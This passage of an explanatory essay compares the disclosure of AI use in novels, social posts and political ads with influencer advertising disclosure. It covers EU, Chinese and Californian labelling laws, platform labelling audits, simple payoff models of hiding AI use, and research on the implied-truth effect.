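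But a standard label can be too narrow. Bertaglia and colleagues suggest that "paid partnership" sounds as if it covers only money, so influencers who receive free products may think it doesn't apply to them. A clear standard also doesn't guarantee that people will use it. According to *Across Platforms and Languages* (2024), laws around the world often require disclosure without saying how, but regulators and advertisers in the Netherlands worked hard to set clear standards. Dutch influencers in the Instagram study still had the lowest disclosure rate of the four countries.

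### Paid posts and AI use

An investigator can trace a paid post to its sponsor through the payment and the contract, which often lists the hashtags, links and phrases the influencer must include. The sponsor is also liable and usually deals with many influencers, so persuading one brand to change its contracts can change a great many posts. The 268 brands on Twitter averaged about 74,000 paid posts each. After the FTC asked for labels at the start of a post in 2019, only nine of the brands clearly moved theirs. Those nine also began to disclose a much larger share of their advertising.

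A novelist who uses a chatbot has no such partner. The AI company sold her a tool but didn't commission the book, and it has no duty to tell her readers. Its records of her conversations are private, and if she runs a model on her own computer, nobody else has a record. Enforcers therefore have to pursue authors one at a time, unless somebody else pays for the work. A publisher, journal or client can put a disclosure clause in a contract, as HP did with its bloggers. Much AI-assisted work, including self-published novels and forum posts, has no one who could require this.

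Businesses that pay creators are more likely to help enforce disclosure of AI use than of advertising. A brand that pays for a hidden advertisement benefits from the secrecy, so it has little reason to drop an influencer for not disclosing the payment. A publisher usually wants to know about AI use because it puts the publisher's copyright and reputation at risk. This may be why some publishers cancelled books quickly on fairly weak evidence, while brands went on commissioning unlabelled posts for years.

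Some AI use is also easier to detect than sponsorship. When Ershov and colleagues removed the labels from advertisements and showed them to active Twitter users, 34% of the users failed to recognise them as sponsored. The leading AI detectors miss a much smaller share of AI-generated text when the author hasn't tried to disguise it. But affiliate links show that detection achieves little if nobody acts on it. Anyone who knows the patterns can spot an affiliate link from its web address, yet about nine in ten of the videos and pins carried no disclosure. Perhaps many creators didn't know the rule, or their viewers didn't mind. In either case, a cheap and accurate AI detector wouldn't be enough to make people disclose.

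Deciding what to disclose is harder for AI use than for advertising. A company has usually either paid for a post or not, though some cases, such as free products, are difficult, and German courts disagreed for several years about which posts counted as advertising. AI use varies by degree, so a single tag modelled on #ad would give readers less information.

The side effect that Ershov and Mitchell found could easily carry over to AI disclosure, because it doesn't depend on a sponsor. In the earlier example, AI was used in 30% of a genre's novels, and readers valued those novels at 80% of a human-written one. With no labels, they valued every novel at 0.94 of a human-written one. If half of the AI-assisted novels were labelled, 15 of the remaining 85 in every hundred would involve AI, and an unlabelled novel would be worth about 0.96. An author who hides her AI use would then gain 0.16 instead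 of 0.14, because other authors' disclosure had raised the value of unlabelled novels.

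## How laws and platform labels change what norms can do

German influencers began labelling most of their advertisements only after public authorities explained the rules and courts started imposing penalties. Since September 2025, laws on AI-generated content have taken effect in China, the EU and California. They mostly bind AI companies, platforms and businesses, leaving novels and much of what private people post to informal pressure. But that pressure now operates among audiences who see some AI labels and have to decide what a missing one means.

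### What the laws require

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that offer AI systems, to mark generated images, audio, video and text so that software can detect them. Deployers, who use AI professionally, must visibly label deepfakes and unreviewed AI text on matters of public interest. Both duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

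A person who uses AI for purely personal purposes is not a deployer, but activity that brings in regular income counts as professional. An influencer who lives off her videos must therefore label a deepfake, while a teenager who posts the same clip for fun doesn't have to. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exclude deepfakes that people make in a personal capacity and share on social media. A draft was stricter about politics, and Conventus Law read it as covering a private person's deepfake of a local mayor, shared to criticise his decisions. The guidelines aren't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could still decide otherwise.

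Ann, the novelist, counts as a deployer because she earns money from her books. She still has nothing to label, because a novel isn't a deepfake and doesn't inform the public about a matter of public interest. A newspaper can also leave AI text unlabelled if someone with relevant knowledge has reviewed its substance, not just its spelling, and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. The duty to label falls on the newspaper, not on a freelancer who writes under its control, so the law doesn't make her tell her editor that she used a chatbot.

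China's rules go much further. Under the Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), in force since 1 September 2025, anyone who publishes AI-generated text, images, audio or video on an online platform must declare it and use the platform's labelling function. Platforms have to check each file for hidden marks and add one of three notices:

- The content is AI-generated, if the file carries a mark.
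- It may be AI-generated, if there is no mark but the user has declared it.
- It is suspected of being AI-generated, if there is neither a mark nor a declaration but the platform finds other traces.

In China, users can ask an AI company for output without a visible label. The company may agree after explaining the user's duty to label it, and must keep the records for at least six months. A Chinese author who hides AI use may therefore leave evidence that an investigator could find later, while readers of an American novel never have such evidence. Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reports that Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and the social network Xiaohongshu were among the companies that introduced measures such as watermarks, disclaimers and detection tools.

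The United States has no general federal duty to disclose AI use. California's AI Transparency Act, the broadest state law on AI content, has applied since 2 August 2026 to companies whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), these companies must embed a hidden mark in generated images, video and audio, offer a free tool that detects it, and give users the option of including a visible label. The Act doesn't cover text. A bill before the state senate in August would have dropped the visible label requirement.

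| Law | Who must act | What it covers | What a private person may leave unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI companies and professional users | Hidden marks on all generated media and text; visible labels on deepfakes and some text | Anything made and shared in a personal capacity |
| China's labelling measures | AI companies, platforms and users | Text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes | Only what they don't publish |
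| California's AI Transparency Act | Large AI companies, and large platforms from 2027 | Images, video and audio | Everything |

Narrower state laws fill some gaps. New York, for example, passed a law in December 2025 that makes advertisers disclose AI-generated performers.

### What platforms do about unlabelled posts

Platforms had begun writing their own rules before most of these laws applied. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) covers the published policies of 40 popular social media platforms, collected between April and June 2025. Eighteen had a policy on disclosing or labelling AI content, and 14 of these had disclosure rules for users, though two only recommended disclosure. Six of the 14, including YouTube, TikTok and Instagram, mainly required it for realistic content that could mislead viewers. Three platforms for creative work, including the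 blogging site Medium, focused more on who had made the work and required disclosure when AI had played a large part in it.

Platforms enforce disclosure rules more gently than their other rules. They remove AI posts that break rules on scams or harassment and may suspend the accounts. When a user fails to disclose AI use, most platforms add the label themselves. Thirteen platforms described doing this, and only five mentioned further penalties for repeat offenders. Only TikTok mentioned users reporting undisclosed AI content, and it put such reports in the same category as harmful deepfakes. Followers therefore have few ways to ask a platform to enforce the norm.

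In an audit that LeeYouk describes, Rijsbosch and colleagues tested how well Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube automatically label AI-generated content. The platforms labelled only 61% of test uploads that carried a standard mark of AI origin, and they often stripped the marks after upload. Of the deepfakes on sensitive subjects that experts had identified, 33% carried a platform's label.

Automatic labelling gives creators little reason to disclose AI use themselves. Suppose a label reduces a post's value by 8%, about the loss in likes measured on TikTok. A creator who adds the label keeps 0.92 of the post's value. If she leaves it off and the platform labels 61% of undisclosed AI posts, she can expect 0.39 × 1 + 0.61 × 0.92, or about 0.95. Getting caught only brings the label she would have added anyway, so she always does better by not disclosing unless there is a further penalty. A penalty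 of about 5% of the post's value would be enough to make her disclose. If the platform caught only 33%, the penalty would have to be about 16%.

Followers could supply that penalty if they knew who had added the label. According to LeeYouk, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, explains whether a label comes from the creator's own disclosure or from a technical signal. Followers can then lose some trust in a creator who was caught by the software but not in one who disclosed. If a platform's label looks the same in both cases, followers can't see the difference that the norm depends on.

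LeeYouk built a prototype that shows each creator's record of past disclosures next to a detector's result. In a test with 15 creators and 15 viewers, viewers used these records to judge whom to trust, but approving of a disclosure didn't consistently make them trust what the picture showed. Such a record might give creators a reason to disclose even when nobody would otherwise find out, though the test used invented scenarios and the participants had no followers to lose.

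### Law as a signal

The legal scholar Richard McAdams argues in *The Expressive Powers of Law* (2015) that laws change behaviour partly by giving people information, apart from any penalty. In one of his examples, the traffic lights at a junction have failed and a passer-by starts directing cars. Drivers tend to follow his signals, although he can't punish anyone, because each driver expects the others to follow them. McAdams also treats a new law as evidence of what the public approves of. After a restaurant smoking ban, a smoker may put out his cigarette even if no inspector ever comes, because he takes the ban as a sign that other diners object and would say so.

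A disclosure law could work the same way on people who are willing to disclose if others do. In the earlier example, Ann discloses when she thinks there is more than a 50% chance that Ben will. If a new law raises her estimate from 40% to 60%, she starts labelling her books without anyone threatening her. Authors with slightly higher thresholds may then follow, as in Granovetter's crowd.

The comparison with the junction only partly fits, though. Once other drivers follow the passer-by, it is in each driver's own interest to follow him too, because ignoring him risks a crash. An author, however, gains by hiding AI use while others disclose it, and a signal alone won't persuade an author who cares only about sales to disclose.

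A law may also be a weak signal if people don't see others obeying it. Dutch influencers mostly ignored advertising rules that they had never seen a court apply to them, and journals' disclosure policies seem to have had little effect on authors. In both cases, people seem not to have seen others comply, or lose anything for not complying. The EU's labelling duties are only four months old, so it is too early to know whether they will lead to either.

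### Law as a price

Rules can also weaken a norm by changing what people think they owe each other. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tested this in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), a 20-week study of late pickups at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Parents had to collect their children by 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay behind when they were late. At the start of the fifth week, six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, less than $3 at the time, for parents more than ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing.

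Lateness rose in the six centres over the next few weeks and settled at about twice its old level. It stayed there after the centres abolished the fine in the seventeenth week. Lateness at the other four centres hardly changed.

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. Parents may at first have seen the teacher's extra time as a favour they shouldn't abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. Or they may have been unsure how the centre would react to lateness, and learned from the small fine that nothing worse would happen.

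Both explanations could apply to AI disclosure. A creator who feels she owes her followers honesty may stop feeling it once a platform takes over the labelling, and she may conclude from the platform's mild response that hiding AI use matters little. A publisher might treat the EU's exemption for reviewed text in the same way. Readers could still want to know that a chatbot drafted an article, but the publisher's lawyers can now say that the law requires only a proper edit.

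The fine at the day-care centres was tiny, however, and larger fines might well have made parents punctual. A business facing a penalty of up to €15 million is unlikely to see it as a fee. Parents also couldn't hide being late, so the study can't show how people react to a small penalty they will probably never have to pay. It covered only ten centres in one city. It shows that a weak penalty can do lasting damage to a working norm, but disclosure of AI use is hardly a working norm in most places, so there may be less to damage.

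The largest companies could treat California's penalties as a cost of doing business. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) sets a penalty of $5,000 per violation and counts each day as a separate violation. A platform that ignored a single duty for a year would owe about $1.8 million, which a company with billions in revenue could easily pay. The total would be far higher if courts counted each unlabelled picture separately. State officials can also seek an injunction, according to Morgan Lewis, and a company can't pay to ignore a court order as easily.

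### The 2026 midterm advertisements

Most election campaigns that used AI in 2026 didn't disclose it, although campaigns should be among the easiest targets for informal enforcement. Opponents and journalists examine every advertisement and have good reasons to expose a fake. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising in the United States, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% of them had no disclosure, Fortune reported. Some used AI in place of stock footage, and others were deepfakes, such as a fabricated monologue by a candidate for the Senate in Texas.

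How many of these videos broke a law is a separate question. No federal law required a label, and in 2024 the Federal Election Commission had declined to write a new rule on AI in campaign advertisements. More than half of the states have laws on deepfakes in elections, but they differ widely:

- Michigan requires a statement on political advertisements that AI generated wholly or substantially, which could include one made of invented street scenes.
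- Florida requires a disclaimer when an advertisement shows a real person doing something that never happened and its makers meant to harm a candidate or to deceive voters about a ballot issue.
- Texas bans deceptive deepfake videos meant to influence an election, but only in its last 30 days.

In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes, one of them on free speech grounds. Most laws worded like Florida's would not cover AI-generated footage used in place of stock footage, and Texas's law would not cover a deepfake released there in the spring.

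The 70% figure therefore can't be read as a rate of lawbreaking. At least 154 of the 220 videos carried no disclosure, so at most 66 did. If state laws covered 110 of the videos, at most 60% of those complied. If the laws covered only 60, all of them could have complied. Calculating the actual rate would require knowing the state, date and content of each advertisement.

The 70% figure is discouraging evidence about norms, with some reservations. Viewers may not expect disclosure for an AI-generated shot of a wheat field, so part of the 70% isn't hidden AI use in the sense used here. But researchers find labelled AI videos more easily than unlabelled ones, so the true share without disclosure is probably higher.

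The reason may be that most of the people who punish a campaign already opposed it. Opponents criticise a deceptive advertisement whether or not it carries a label, and supporters rarely abandon their own side over one. A campaign therefore loses very little by angering the other party's voters, unlike a novelist, who loses buyers by angering her readers. A label also weakens a deepfake more than an ordinary policy message. Readers in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues were persuaded by arguments regardless of who had written them, but a fabricated monologue loses much of its force once viewers know that the candidate never gave it.

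### What a missing label comes to mean

Labels can mislead people about content that doesn't carry one. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook, Adam Bear and colleagues put warnings on some false news headlines and left others unmarked. People who saw no warnings were willing to share 29.8% of the false headlines. People who saw warnings on some headlines were willing to share 16.1% of the marked ones and 36.2% of the unmarked false ones. They apparently took a missing warning as a sign that somebody had checked the story.

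On these numbers, if warnings cover a share *s* of false headlines, people share on average 16.1*s* + 36.2(1 − *s*) per cent of them. This is below 29.8% only when *s* is above about 32%, so at lower coverage the warnings increase the sharing of false headlines overall. The threshold assumes that people react the same way whatever the coverage, and it comes from data on false headlines, not AI images. But the platforms in the audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues labelled 33% of the deepfakes, barely above the threshold, so we shouldn't assume that current coverage is high enough.

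The counterpart for AI labels is the implied-authenticity effect, in which labelling some items makes unlabelled ones seem more genuine. The model of hidden advertising in the previous section predicts this effect, and a study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, which LeeYouk cites, found a closely related one. Labels on AI-generated images made people less likely to believe the accompanying claims, whether true or false, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images. Participants treated a label about how an image was made as evidence of whether the claim was true.

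Some people make the opposite mistake and dismiss real evidence because it "looks like AI". This helps anyone with something to hide, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. People probably accept unlabelled fakes when they trust a platform to label everything, and doubt genuine photographs when they think labels are worthless. Members of r/RealOrAI, who became increasingly suspicious, seem to have been moving towards doubting genuine images.

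Labelling genuine items as well may reduce the implied-authenticity effect. When Pennycook and colleagues also labelled true headlines as verified in their experiments, the effect disappeared, because people no longer had to guess what a missing warning meant. The "human-written" marks on novels could work the same way if someone checked them.

### Comparing the three kinds of enforcement

| | Audiences and peers | Platforms | Law |
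|---|---|---|---|
| How they detect hidden AI use | Style, blunders and detection software | Marks in files and automatic classifiers | Complaints and requests for information |
| What they can reach | Any work whose audience cares | Mostly realistic images, audio and video on their own site | Deepfakes and some text in the EU; almost anything posted online in China |
| What a mistake costs the accused | Reputation, sometimes a contract | A wrong label, and perhaps a smaller audience | A fine or legal costs |
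| How the accused can appeal | Usually only in public | Rarely, for a wrong label | Through the courts |

Audiences can enforce disclosure in the widest range of cases, but with the weakest safeguards. Readers can stop buying a novel without a statute, so informal enforcement covers Ann's book even though the AI Act doesn't. However, the author whose agent dropped her over one detector result had nobody independent to appeal to. A regulator has to show which rule someone broke and can be overruled, so it will make fewer mistakes but handle far fewer cases.

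Public enforcers also depend on staff and on people reporting violations. The AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body, runs a complaint tool for reports about the AI companies it supervises, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A viewer who spots an advertiser's unlabelled deepfake will usually need to go to a national authority. The Commission notes that enforcement depends on member states designating those authorities and giving them enough resources.

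Platforms handle so many posts that even a low error rate produces many false labels. If a platform receives 10 million posts a day, 8 million of them made without AI, and its detector wrongly flags one in a thousand of those, it will falsely label 8,000 posts a day. Each false accusation appears next to the work itself, and few of the people affected can get it removed. Gao and colleagues found 13 platforms that labeled posts automatically, and only Pinterest and Vimeo let users appeal a wrong label. The Chinese measures require platforms to mark suspected AI content but don't give users a way to contest the label. In the EU, the Digital Services Act gives users a right to complain when a platform removes a post or restricts its visibility, but it is less clear whether that right covers a wrong label alone.

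Law may help norms most by giving audiences better evidence, since a few hundred companies are easier to regulate than millions of creators. More than 180 organisations had signed the EU's voluntary code on marking and labelling by the start of August. From January 2027, California will require platforms with more than two million monthly users to detect standard marks of origin, show them to users and stop knowingly stripping them, which is the failure the audit found. Viewers who can see that an image came from a generator won't have to rely on clues such as strange-looking hands to accuse someone, and creators who hide their use of AI are more likely to be caught. These measures help little with prose, which easily loses hidden marks, so readers of novels, essays and forum posts will still judge mostly by style.
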